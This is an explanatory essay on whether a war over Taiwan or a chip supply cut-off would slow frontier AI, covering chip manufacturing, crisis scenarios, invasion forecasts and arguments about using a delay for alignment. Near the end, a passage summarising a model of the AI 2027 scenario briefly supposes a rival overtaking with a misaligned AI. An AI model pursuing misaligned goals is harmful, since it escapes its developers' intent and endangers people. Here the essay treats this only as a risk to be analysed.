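# Whether a war over Taiwan or a chip supply disruption would slow frontier AI progress

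## How AI chips are made and how a Taiwan crisis could stop them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. That work runs on specialised processors called AI chips, and one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all of them. Most of its factories are in Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that the People's Republic of China claims as its territory and has never ruled out taking by force. A war or blockade there could cut AI developers off from new chips.

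Writers on AI disagree about what would follow a war over Taiwan or a disruption to the chip supply. Some expect it to delay dangerous AI systems and leave more time for alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, though they do not propose war as a way to get that delay. Others think that software would keep improving without new chips, or that war would push AI into hurried state programmes. These views all depend on what the chips are for, who makes them, and which kinds of crisis would stop production.

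### What the chips are for

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and it produces an answer by combining its input with them through multiplication and addition. To set the parameters, a training program feeds the model text, measures how far off its predictions are, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a good part of everything people have written. The individual operations are simple but very numerous, and AI chips are useful because they do a great many at once. This computing power is called compute, and a chip's speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per second.

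Developers use compute to train finished models, to run experiments that test whether a new method works before committing a full training run to it, and for inference, which means running the finished model for customers or inside the company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a running estimate by a research group that tracks AI hardware, treats the total number of chips and its growth rate as a key factor in all three. Many chips can do any of this work, so a developer that lost its supply of new ones could continue all three activities but would have to choose which to shrink.

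The number of chips used to train leading AI models has grown fast. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips, and reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 of a newer type, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie. It also cites a breakdown of the growth in training compute: about 40% came from using more chips, 27% from using better ones and 33% from longer training runs. So roughly two thirds of the growth depended on newly made chips, and a halt in production would stop that part. Training runs could still get longer, but not indefinitely.

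Chips and the computing time on them account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies whose accounts allow a breakdown, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

### From a design to a data centre

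Nvidia, which owns no chip factories, released its H100 AI chip in 2022 at about $34,000 each. Its engineers in the United States write an abstract model of the circuit's logic, use software to turn the model into a physical layout, and test the layout in simulation. This takes a year or longer. They design for one manufacturing process, following the manufacturer's technical rules, so a finished design is hard to move to another manufacturer. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design AI chips in much the same way. China's main designer is Huawei.

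Nvidia then sends its files to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips in a fab, a factory that prints circuits on silicon wafers. A leading-edge fab prints the smallest and fastest circuits. Each wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. The fab coats it with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light on it through a photomask, which works like a stencil. Developing the coating leaves a pattern of gaps, and chemicals etch the material underneath through those gaps. The fab then removes the coating and starts the next layer. The process takes hundreds of steps like these, and a little contamination at any of them can ruin a chip. Nearly all the steps are automatic, but engineers still have to monitor and maintain the machines.

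Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan could not make the H100 without these machines, and a replacement fab in any other country would need them too.

A processor this fast also needs fast memory next to it. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory chips with connections running vertically through the silicon. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make most of it. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and Epoch AI thinks it was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. At that time, a Micron executive described "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry.

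The memory goes to TSMC for advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one AI chip. Workers cut the wafer into rectangles called dies and test them. TSMC's main packaging process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), then places a good H100 die beside six stacks of HBM on a slab that carries the wiring between them. Taiwan therefore does two essential steps, making the processor dies and packaging them. TSMC is also building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but AI companies can't use dies from those fabs until someone packages them.

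Taiwanese firms also do much of the next stage, making circuit boards, servers and racks. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system has 150 supply partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, and AMD's Helios system relies on Taiwanese packaging companies and on server makers such as Wistron and Inventec. A Taiwan crisis would disrupt these suppliers too, though losing TSMC would be the largest loss.

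Most of the servers end up in American data centres. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made there. The physical trade is fairly small in value. Epoch AI estimates that the four chip designers it covers spent about $53 billion in 2025 on the parts and assembly of their AI chips, including dies, HBM and packaging.

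### What could interrupt the supply

People say "a Taiwan crisis" for events that would do very different things to a chip factory.

The mildest scenario is a quarantine, in which China's coast guard, acting as police rather than as an enemy force, would stop, inspect or turn back ships bound for Taiwan on customs or safety grounds. Beijing could tighten or relax it from week to week and deny that it amounted to war. Finished chips are light and can leave by air, so a quarantine at sea would mainly affect what the fabs need to operate, such as fuel for power stations, chemicals and gases. Whether it reduced chip output would depend on how strict it was and whether shipowners and their insurers would still accept the voyage. The coast guard already runs patrols of the kind a quarantine would need. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports 72 incursions in the first eleven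 months of 2026, including law-enforcement patrols on 12 and 30 November in the exclusive economic zone off Taiwan's east coast.

In a naval blockade, which international law treats as an act of war, warships and aircraft close Taiwan's ports and airspace to all traffic. Taiwan could not export chips or import memory from Korea. It imports nearly all its fuel and its fabs run day and night, so the effect on production would depend heavily on how long the blockade lasted. Fuel stocks might cover a short one. The fabs and their machines would survive, and production could resume after the blockade ended.

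Fighting during an invasion could damage the fabs, or one side could destroy them to keep them from the other. The fabs could also survive intact but sit idle, without power, deliveries or ASML technicians and with few of their own engineers. To an AI company in California, these cases would look alike for the first few months. They would differ later, because restarting an intact fab is different from building a new one.

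A wider war between the United States and China would be the worst case for the supply chain. It could reach South Korea and Japan, which both host American forces. South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips need, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals and tools that fabs use. Even factories outside Taiwan, such as those in Arizona, could be left without the supplies they need to make AI chips.

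From here on, "chip cut-off" means the loss of all or most of Taiwan's chip output, whatever the cause. A long blockade would probably cause a cut-off, but a quarantine might cause a much smaller loss.

Governments can also restrict chip supply in peacetime. Export controls are rules that ban or require a license for selling chips, or the tools to make them, to another country. The United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a further American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese regulators, meanwhile, have been weighing a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign chip factories, including TSMC's. This decoupling mainly changes who gets the chips, whereas a supply cut-off would reduce how many are made.

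The Council on Foreign Relations article also argues from the Chinese proposal that if Xi Jinping, China's leader, wanted Taiwan for its fabs, it would make little sense to wean Chinese companies off them, and that Beijing's claim to the island is far older than the AI boom. That seems right, but the less China's AI industry needs TSMC, the less it would lose in a war that stopped TSMC's production, while the American industry would lose as much as ever.

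### The Taiwan Strait in late 2026

In early November 2026, China massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the western Pacific without announcing an exercise, according to a senior Taiwanese security official cited by Lee and Blanchard (2026) in *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say*. The official said the deployment was larger than Justice Mission 2025, one of the two large named exercises around Taiwan that year listed in CSIS's *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*. The drills included simulated attacks on cities and involved ships from three of China's regional commands, which suggested to the official that China was rehearsing a blockade and wider operations beyond it. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, argues more cautiously that the surge of October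 and November was probably several operations that happened to overlap, not one coordinated exercise.

The daily counts closer to the island partly support the cautious reading. Connell reports 294 Chinese military flights around Taiwan in November, the most in any month of 2026 but 27% fewer than in November 2025. Naval vessels near Taiwan averaged fewer than eight a day, so most of the big fleet must have been somewhere else. Flights fell to about four a day in the week of the summit in Shenzhen, and to none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections.

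That summit, on 19 November, was the third meeting of the year between Xi and the American president, Donald Trump, after Beijing in May and Washington in September. Xi has pressed Trump on Taiwan each time. In May he warned of conflict if the United States mishandled the question. In Shenzhen he urged Trump to "keep doing the right thing", according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) relays the Chinese state agency's account, in which Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. This old American formula stops short of opposing independence. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports an agreement to map out an action plan for "strategic stability", but no details have been published. A fourth meeting is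 due in Miami in December, and the trade truce between the two countries runs out on 10 January 2027. Trump has held back approval of an arms sale to Taiwan worth about $14 billion and treats it as leverage in negotiations.

### How likely a conflict is

Xi has told his armed forces to be able to take Taiwan by 2027, a goal he has not withdrawn, and for years American officials planned around that date. Officials who spoke to Reuters for a story published on 1 October 2026 now think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). One reason is that Beijing hopes Taiwan's 2028 election will produce a friendlier government. The other is a purge in the Chinese military. The commission that runs the armed forces normally has seven members and now has two, one of them Xi, according to 張 (2026),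 *路透揭美研判中國2028前侵台可能性降低! 「台灣大選成關鍵變數」*, a Taiwanese summary of the same story.

How much the purge lowers the risk of war is debatable. Hobepappel (2026), in a brief for an Estonian defence institute, notes that China went to war in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962 despite being badly unprepared, because Mao saw a threat he could not ignore. Hobepappel still expects Xi to hold off in the coming years, as long as Taiwan does not declare independence or cross another of Beijing's red lines.

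Numerical forecasts are scarcer and older. One source is the forecasting site Metaculus, where the user casens (2022) opened the question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* By November 2025, 886 people had answered it, and the site also ran related questions. The other source is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, which gives the consensus of a panel of forecasters.

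| Forecast | When made | Event | Deadline | Counts a blockade? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| casens (Metaculus) | Nov 2025 | Full-scale invasion | 2028 | No | 10% |
| Metaculus, related question | Nov 2025 | China controls at least half of Taiwan | Before 2030 | Not by itself | 13% |
| Metaculus, related question | Nov 2025 | Full-scale blockade | Before 2030 | Yes | 40% |
| Metaculus, related question | Nov 2025 | Full-scale blockade | Before 2035 | Yes | 70% |
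| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Late 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island | 25 May 2026 | Yes | 1% |
| US officials, in The Straits Times | Oct 2026 | Invasion | Before 2028 | No | "Unlikely", no figure |

The "2028" in the first row seems to mean the start of that year, which would make it a forecast for the period up to the end of 2027. The forecast for "2026" on the same question was 0.4% when six weeks of 2025 remained. Every percentage in the table is about a year old, so none reflects the summits of 2026 or the autumn deployment. No attack occurred in the six months that the RAND panel was asked about.

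The 1% and 40% estimates are hard to reconcile. A 1% risk every six months from late 2025 to the end of 2029 adds up to only about 8%. Reaching 40% would take about 6% every six months, or a much higher risk near the end of the decade. The second is plausible. The American officials think force becomes likelier after 2028 if Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing regards as separatist, wins again. In the local elections of 28 November 2026, the DPP went from holding five of the island's 22 mayor and county head posts to ten, and Ha (2026) judges in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* that this makes a DPP victory in 2028 more likely. But only 90 people had answered the blockade question, about a tenth as many as had answered the invasion question, and that is a small sample for an estimate as high as 40%.

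Forecasters consider a blockade much more likely than a conquest, even if their estimates are heavily discounted. A blockade would leave the fabs standing, but their exports would be stuck on the island and their fuel would run down.

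## The case that a chip cut-off would delay AI and buy time

Several of the writers who expect a Taiwan war to slow AI came to the idea while forecasting something else, usually the year in which AI will be able to do most human work. Put together, their texts make a chain of five claims:

1. Frontier AI improves largely because developers use more compute each year.
2. That growth depends on new chips, which come through Taiwan.
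3. Nobody could replace Taiwan's output quickly.
4. After a chip cut-off, dangerous AI capabilities would therefore arrive later.
5. Later is safer, because alignment researchers, governments and the public would have more time to prepare.

Forecasters have argued at some length that a chip cut-off would delay AI. Fewer people argue that the delay would make AI safer, and they do so reluctantly because a war would cause it.

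### War as a missed deadline

The most detailed argument for a delay is in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They wrote it for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten conditions that must all be met for AGI to exist by 2043, estimate the probability of each given that the earlier ones are met, and multiply the probabilities to get 0.4%.

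Half of the list is technical steps, such as inventing the algorithms (60% likely) and hugely expanding the production of chips and power (46%). The other half is setbacks the world would have to avoid, which they call derailments, including war. They estimate a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would push AGI past the deadline, for a 30% chance of derailment by war. Their main example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, after which they expect AI developers to get far fewer chips from TSMC for many years.

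The 30% is the chance of missing the 2043 date, so it depends on how close to 2043 AGI would otherwise have arrived. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if AGI came by 2043, it would come near the end of the period, when even a few lost years could matter. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 can accept their whole account of the chip industry and still think that a war would rarely delay AGI beyond 2043. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, their forum post about the paper, they reject the idea that a war would make AGI impossible.

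One critic there wrote that their estimation strategy "looks crazy to me" but agreed that disruptions tend to slow technology down. A more serious criticism is that the list includes events that would derail AI but none that would speed it up, such as an international race to build AGI. When the critic added three hypothetical events of this second kind, each with a 5% chance of putting AGI on track by 2043, the overall probability rose from 0.4% to about 14%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that counting such events would give much higher numbers. A war over Taiwan might itself start a race, so their 30% covers only one of the ways it could affect AI.

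### From lost chips to lost months

In *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Baram Sosis argues that a conflict "would almost certainly slow down progress in AI" by disrupting access to compute. Sosis cites an estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a 2022 estimate that world production of microprocessors would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

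These estimates differ partly because the shorter one is about matching TSMC's technology, while the longer one is about rebuilding the world's volume of production, along with the toolmakers and engineering know-how behind it. A rival could match TSMC's best process in 20 months and still have far too few fabs. The 15-year figure also dates from 2022. A commenter under Sosis's post pointed out that TSMC's Arizona fab is now running, and expected a smaller slowdown than that figure implies.

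Turning a hardware loss into a delay in AI takes one more assumption, about how much of AI's progress comes from hardware. The AI 2027 scenario, a detailed story about AI research automating itself, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumes an even split. Half of past progress came from more compute and half from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur model from 2025, borrows that rule to work out what an invasion would do. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.)

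The rule allows a rough calculation of the delay. Suppose compute stood still for 20 months while methods kept improving at the old pace. Developers would make 10 months' worth of progress in that time and end up 10 months behind. But experiments on new methods need chips too, and if a shortage slowed them, the delay would be between 10 and 20 months. With the 15-year estimate, the same calculation gives a delay of between 7.5 and 15 years. The length of the delay therefore depends mostly on how long the shortage lasts, and then on whether better methods need more compute.

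A commenter on *US restricts GPU sales to China*, a LessWrong discussion of the American export controls of October 2022, assumed that any attempt to invade Taiwan would destroy TSMC, and thought this would set back the growth of AI models "by years, possibly decades". (GPUs are the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells.) Part of the reasoning is that setbacks compound. New fabs need enormous investment, which costs more when investors fear another war, and manufacturers get better at making chips only by making a lot of them. Chip sales would also fall further behind the growth that AI developers were counting on. Epoch AI measured that growth at about 2.5 times a year, so after two years of flat sales the industry would be selling less than a sixth of the computing power expected on that trend.

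### Whether Samsung or Intel could take over

A critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked why AI would need TSMC at all. The critic estimated that Samsung was only about one generation of technology behind TSMC and Intel about two, and added that Nvidia had recently made its leading graphics processors at Samsung.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that AGI is possible without TSMC but argued that losing it would cause a delay of a few years. Nvidia would first have to bid for capacity in Samsung's fabs, and Samsung would have to work out which existing contracts it could get out of. Engineers at both companies would then have to adapt the chip designs to Samsung's manufacturing rules, make new photomasks, start production and fix the faults that spoil early batches. TSMC's other customers would all be looking for a new manufacturer at the same time, so Samsung would need to build more fabs before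 Nvidia could return to its old volume. Companies might put off building them until they knew whether the war would spread or die down.

They also doubted that Nvidia would win the bidding. Apple was making about $10 billion in profit a month and would lose it without chips, so it could pay almost anything. That example is out of date, because AI companies now spend so much on chips that Nvidia could probably outbid a phone maker. Their other example has held up better. If AI demand became so large that Nvidia was already using much of Samsung's capacity as well as TSMC's, Samsung would have little spare capacity for Nvidia to move to.

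The substitution argument shifted their view somewhat. They acknowledged that their odds might be too high because they had assumed the industry would stay as concentrated in Taiwan as it was in 2023. They suggested that losing TSMC alone would give about even odds of missing the 2043 deadline if AGI was otherwise due in the five or ten years before it. The paper's figure for severe wars in general was 75%.

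### A war that starts for other reasons

Much writing about Taiwan and AI treats the chips as a reason to fight. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that China could erase America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI by taking the island. AI forecasters tend to make a similar assumption. In the original AI 2027 scenario, China's leaders consider an invasion or a blockade only because the United States has more compute. In another scenario that Sosis mentions, China blockades Taiwan as late as 2034 in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects.

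Sosis thinks a war could easily come sooner, for older reasons unrelated to AGI. Xi was 72 when the post appeared and would probably like to take Taiwan in his lifetime. China's slowing growth and ageing population may persuade its leaders that their best chance is in the next few years. Its armed forces have been building landing barges and practising amphibious landings with civilian ferries. Users of Manifold, a site for betting play money on future events, then put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Sosis thought the 22% was a bit high and had bet against it, and forecasters on Metaculus gave less than half that figure.

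The argument also depends on when advanced AI arrives. When many forecasters expected AI to start rapidly improving itself around 2027, there was little time for an unrelated war to come first. Sosis then noticed that a newer model from the AI 2027 team, run with one forecaster's settings, projected superintelligence in 2034, which leaves several more years for a war to start. Kokotajlo objected in the comments that this misrepresented the team, since his own forecast was earlier. Sosis corrected the post and conceded that readers who are confident superintelligence will be well on its way before 2030 should give the argument less weight.

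The length of the delay would depend on when the war starts. If it starts because advanced AI is close, developers will already have most of the chips they need, and both governments will be ready to spend heavily on AI. If it starts earlier, for reasons unconnected with AI, the industry will still need several more rounds of growth when the cut-off comes, so the delay could be much longer.

Since Sosis wrote, American officials have come to think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely. The argument that a war could come before advanced AI still works for people who expect advanced AI in the 2030s, but it is weaker for people who expect it sooner.

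### What traders bet

Manifold also has a market on this question, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, which stood at 18% in December 2025. Its creator wanted to know whether the damage to the chip industry would outweigh the boost from a huge military research effort. If a war breaks out, the creator plans to settle the market using a Metaculus forecast of the date of AGI. If no war happens, the bets are void, so the price is an estimate of a war's effect on timelines, not of its likelihood.

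An 18% chance of shorter timelines leaves 82% for all other outcomes, including a war that makes no difference. One trader thought any war would probably be too short for military research to outweigh the loss of chips. Another pointed out that nobody will be able to see how AI would have developed without the war, a problem that no rule can fix.

The price is weak evidence. Traders had bet only a few hundred units of play money, and the market can stay open until 2070, so there is little reward for correcting a bad price. Still, the few people who bet leaned clearly towards a delay.

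### Why later might be safer, and at what price

In the 2022 export-control discussion, commenters also argued about whether a delay is worth having. The commenter who foresaw decades of lost growth thought China should spend whatever it took to get advanced chips if it wanted to lead the world. Another replied that this was backwards, because anyone who believes that ever larger models will become extremely powerful should expect them to kill people, including those in the country that builds them. A third pointed out that this follows only if alignment is also very hard.

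A few extra years would add little safety if alignment is easy, but they could add a great deal if it is hard and researchers use the time well. Researchers could keep studying existing models while new chips were scarce, and legislatures and international negotiators, who work slowly, would have longer to agree on rules.

The third participant also gave a reason for a country to race anyway. If alignment is hard, other countries will build dangerous AI whatever one country does, so holding back achieves nothing. This is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but it applies much less to a cut-off, which would deprive American and Chinese developers of Taiwanese chips at the same time, though perhaps not equally.

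Extra years may still not help with safety. The amateur model from 2025 assumes that an invasion cuts the flow of new chips to American AI companies by a factor of 12 to 18. In its simulations, very capable AI generally arrives later, but the American lead over China also shrinks. The hopeful ending of AI 2027 depends on that lead, because the leading American company uses it to slow down and fix its AI's alignment. The model's invasion dates, March and November 2026, are outdated, but its distinction between a later arrival and a longer lead is still useful. Sosis has a related worry that if governments came to see AI as a weapon during the war, there would be little room for safety research.

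Even people who lean towards welcoming the delay say the harm would be terrible. One participant in the 2022 debate hesitantly judged the loss of TSMC "good" because it would at least restrict the growth of compute, which almost no other proposal would do. The same person said the damage to lives, prosperity and peace between states would be enormous, and added that wars seldom solve problems without great harm. Taiwan has about 23 million people. The chip shortage of the pandemic years, which was tiny by comparison, idled car factories.

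None of these writers proposes a war or any attack on the fabs as a way to slow AI. Sosis asks AI forecasters to say whether their models leave out a war over Taiwan, and to publish separate forecasts of what would happen to AI if one began.

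## The case that war would not buy time, or would make AI more dangerous

People doubt that a war over Taiwan would buy time for different reasons. Some think AI would keep improving almost as fast without Taiwan's chips. Others expect a real delay but doubt that anyone would use it well. Still others worry mainly that the war might frighten governments into building AI faster and less carefully.

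### Progress without new chips

On one view, a war would barely slow AI progress. A chip cut-off would stop deliveries, but the chips already in data centres would keep running. Developers would also keep finding better methods, so the same chips would produce more capable models each year. If AI systems took over most AI research, the industry would gain a vast number of researchers without building new fabs.

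The claim about installed chips is true only for a while. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts the working life of an AI chip at only a few years. Developers could rely on existing chips during a one-year blockade, but not throughout the 15-year shortage in the most pessimistic estimate.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation of AI research. The estimate assumes that research keeps yielding progress at the rate suggested by limited data and that nothing else slows it. If the estimate is right, and automation were complete when the war began, the tenfold speed-up would arrive before rivals caught up with TSMC's technology, even if they took only 20 months,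 the optimistic estimate.

A shortage of compute for experiments could keep AI from speeding up its own research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats AI research as having two inputs, thinking and compute. If these are gross complements, extra thinking can't make up for missing chips, and a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute. If thinking can replace compute, the same researchers could plan better and run fewer experiments. For progress to keep accelerating, AI's self-improvement would also have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

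The evidence on compute is mixed. The 2026 estimate comes with a warning that the intelligence explosion would fail if experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs, and it is unclear whether they must.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They raise this as a problem for treaties that restrict AI, but it is equally a problem for anyone counting on a shortage of fabs to slow AI. They give no date, though, and it could happen long after new fabs have opened.

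### A delay that nobody uses

A delay in AI progress could still do little good. Alignment researchers test their ideas on large models, which need the same chips as other AI work, and a company short of compute would probably put paying customers and its next model ahead of safety experiments. Governments would also need a plan for using the extra years. Meanwhile, developers would keep improving their methods, and when new fabs opened they could apply all those improvements at once to a much larger supply of chips. AI writers call this stored potential an overhang. Dangerous AI would then arrive a few years later, and perhaps more suddenly.

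Sosis looked for forecasts of how AI would develop during a Taiwan war and found only discussions that were more than two years old. This is some evidence that nobody is planning for that situation, though a lack of recent forecasts doesn't show that governments and AI companies have no plans.

One participant in a 2025 forum discussion of a Taiwan invasion accepted that it might delay advanced AI by a couple of years. But they guessed that China would own a larger share of the best chips once the industry had rebuilt, though they called this "very, very unclear". The race would then be closer than before the war, and the delay might be followed by a more dangerous period.

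*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a fictional rewrite of the AI 2027 scenario, tells a happier story. China invades in late 2026, and TSMC's engineers wreck their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. New factories will take more than four years to build, so compute stops growing. Chinese researchers build an AI slightly better than their best human colleague, but thousands of copies think so alike that they are worth about ten very fast co-workers. Progress becomes very slow by the end of 2027, and campaigners have a chance to persuade the American and Chinese leaders to limit new chip factories until someone has solved alignment.

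In this story, the delay helps only if people get that treaty before the foundries open. The story stops three years before then. In a reply, the AI 2027 team complained that it ended too soon and asked about 2028 and 2029. An overhang could also build up in the story, since the Chinese researchers think they could make their AI up to a hundred times more efficient. If they achieved even part of that during the shortage, AI capabilities would jump once the new foundries opened.

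### Leaders who discover AI in the middle of a war

The argument that war would make AI more dangerous starts from what leaders believe. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether Xi thinks human-level AI is near, and they think the perceptions of top leaders in China and the United States matter most. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They also take America's repeated loosening of its chip export controls as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently been racing either.

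*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers what would happen if governments came to treat AI as a matter of national survival during the fighting, which Sosis calls securitization. Sosis predicts attacks on fabs and data centres, assassinations, and secret AI programmes like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Securitization would also crowd out safety research and leave almost no chance for the United States and China to coordinate on AI.

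Sosis then concedes that the United States and China could delay advanced AI significantly if they sabotaged each other hard enough. The most violent version of the war would therefore be the one most likely to slow AI. In one scenario, described in a footnote, China disables American fabs, perhaps with cyberattacks, the United States does the same to Chinese fabs, and possibly nobody is left making chips. The United States might then have an advantage because it already owns more chips.

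Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make AI less safe even without a war. Advanced AI is faster and easier to build without regard to safety, so a side that badly wants to be first will move time and money away from safety research. Secrecy would make it harder to debate the risks publicly, and harder for the rivals to work together on essential safety research. They quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind an enemy. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* adds that a state project meant to win a conflict and defend democracy could instead provoke that conflict and damage democracy.

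Attacks on data centres are the least certain part of this case. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war just to stop a nuclear-armed rival's computing, although they think a government might risk it if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself. If a war were already under way, it is unclear whether either side would hit targets on the other's home soil. Sosis doesn't know whether the United States could bomb the Chinese mainland without a nuclear response.

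McGuire and Ottinger, in *Formosa*, put a number on the loss of cooperation. McGuire, who did the analysis, starts with a 10% chance that AI or a biological disaster kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, of which AI accounts for 7 points. He then assumes that:

- 40% of this risk is reducible;
- three quarters of the reducible part depends on international coordination;
- 65% of that depends on the United States and China.

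Multiplying these gives about 2 percentage points of risk that the two countries could remove by cooperating. If an invasion cut the prospects for cooperation by a third, the risk would rise by about 0.64 points.

McGuire says his inputs are made up for illustration, so the result shows the structure of the argument better than the size of the effect. He also adds the 0.64 points, which assume that the invasion happens, to a nuclear risk of 0.9 points that already includes a 37% chance of invasion. Multiplying the 0.64 by the same 37% would give about 0.24 points.

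Commenters under the post objected that it ignored chips, which they thought probably mattered more than any factor it included. One of them also thought an invasion might make a deal on AI more likely, since fear of war can push governments to negotiate as well as to race. The objection about chips also applies to the wider argument that war would make AI more dangerous, because few people have tried to weigh that danger against the delay from losing chips.

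### AI 2027 with Taiwan destroyed

The amateur model from 2025 that reruns AI 2027 with Taiwan destroyed tests whether the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, would still be far enough ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, to reach the scenario's hopeful ending. Under the model's interpretation of AI 2027, proving that OpenBrain's AI is safe takes one to seven months longer than building it, so OpenBrain needs a lead of roughly that length.

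In May 2025 OpenBrain has about nine times as much compute as DeepCent. Its compute grows 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's grows fivefold, so in peacetime China would draw level in January 2031. The model then adds three events:

- The invasion cuts OpenBrain's supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18.
- Each government merges its AI companies, which multiplies the leading company's compute by 2.5. China does this in May 2026 and the United States does it right after the invasion.
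- In some runs China steals OpenBrain's best model in January 2027 and catches up at once.

The model converts compute into progress with the equation k′ = √C · f(k), where k is how capable a company's AI is, k′ is how fast that is rising, C is the company's compute, and f(k) is how much the AI helps its own development. The square root follows from AI 2027's even split between compute and better methods, and it means that four times the compute doubles the speed of progress. Both countries have the same f, so the one with the larger running total of √C, which the simulation adds up month by month, is ahead. In a second version, progress is proportional to C itself, because once AIs do the research, the amount of thinking depends on how many chips they run on.

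| Progress depends on | Invasion | Other events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of compute | Either date | No theft | United States keeps its lead |
| Square root of compute | March 2026 | Theft | American lead shrinks to 3 months |
| Square root of compute | November 2026 | Theft | American lead shrinks to 8 months |
| Compute | March 2026 | American merger | China draws level in mid-2028 |
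| Compute | November 2026 | American merger | China draws level in late 2028 |
| Compute | November 2026 | No American merger | China draws level in early 2028 |

The model's author concludes that three months would not be enough to reach the safe ending. Eight months might be enough in theory, but if OpenBrain slowed down, DeepCent could overtake it with a misaligned AI. Humanity would then need luck with alignment, a slowdown on both sides, or a weaker but aligned AI that could hold a stronger misaligned one in check.

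The result depends heavily on one choice in the code. According to the accompanying text, both countries would have to rely on their own chips after an invasion, but the simulation cuts only the American supply. DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year through the war, so the American lead was almost bound to shrink. A smaller imbalance between the two countries is easier to defend. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), also by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's.

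The shortage in the model is also brief. After the cut, American chip supply grows 3.4-fold a year again, which makes up a 12- to 18-fold loss in two to two and a half years. The merger offsets most of the delay, since multiplying compute by 2.5 is worth about nine months of normal growth. In the second version, OpenBrain needs about 41 months to do 3 × 10²⁹ operations with a November 2026 invasion and a merger, compared with about 39 months at the same growth rates with neither. The war and merger together therefore delay OpenBrain by only about two months, and a government could order a merger without a war.

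For these reasons the model is more useful for showing how a war could shrink a lead than for estimating a delay. It also leaves out sabotage of data centres and any harm to safety research from secrecy or haste. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post, describes a wider war that China's side wins. One commenter on the post thought a collapse in trade, attacks on power grids and large-scale cyberwar would significantly delay advanced AI in both countries.

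### Which views fit together

Anyone who thinks war would hardly slow AI has to reject the view that it would buy time. They can argue that the delay would be wasted only as a fallback, in case they are wrong about the slowdown.

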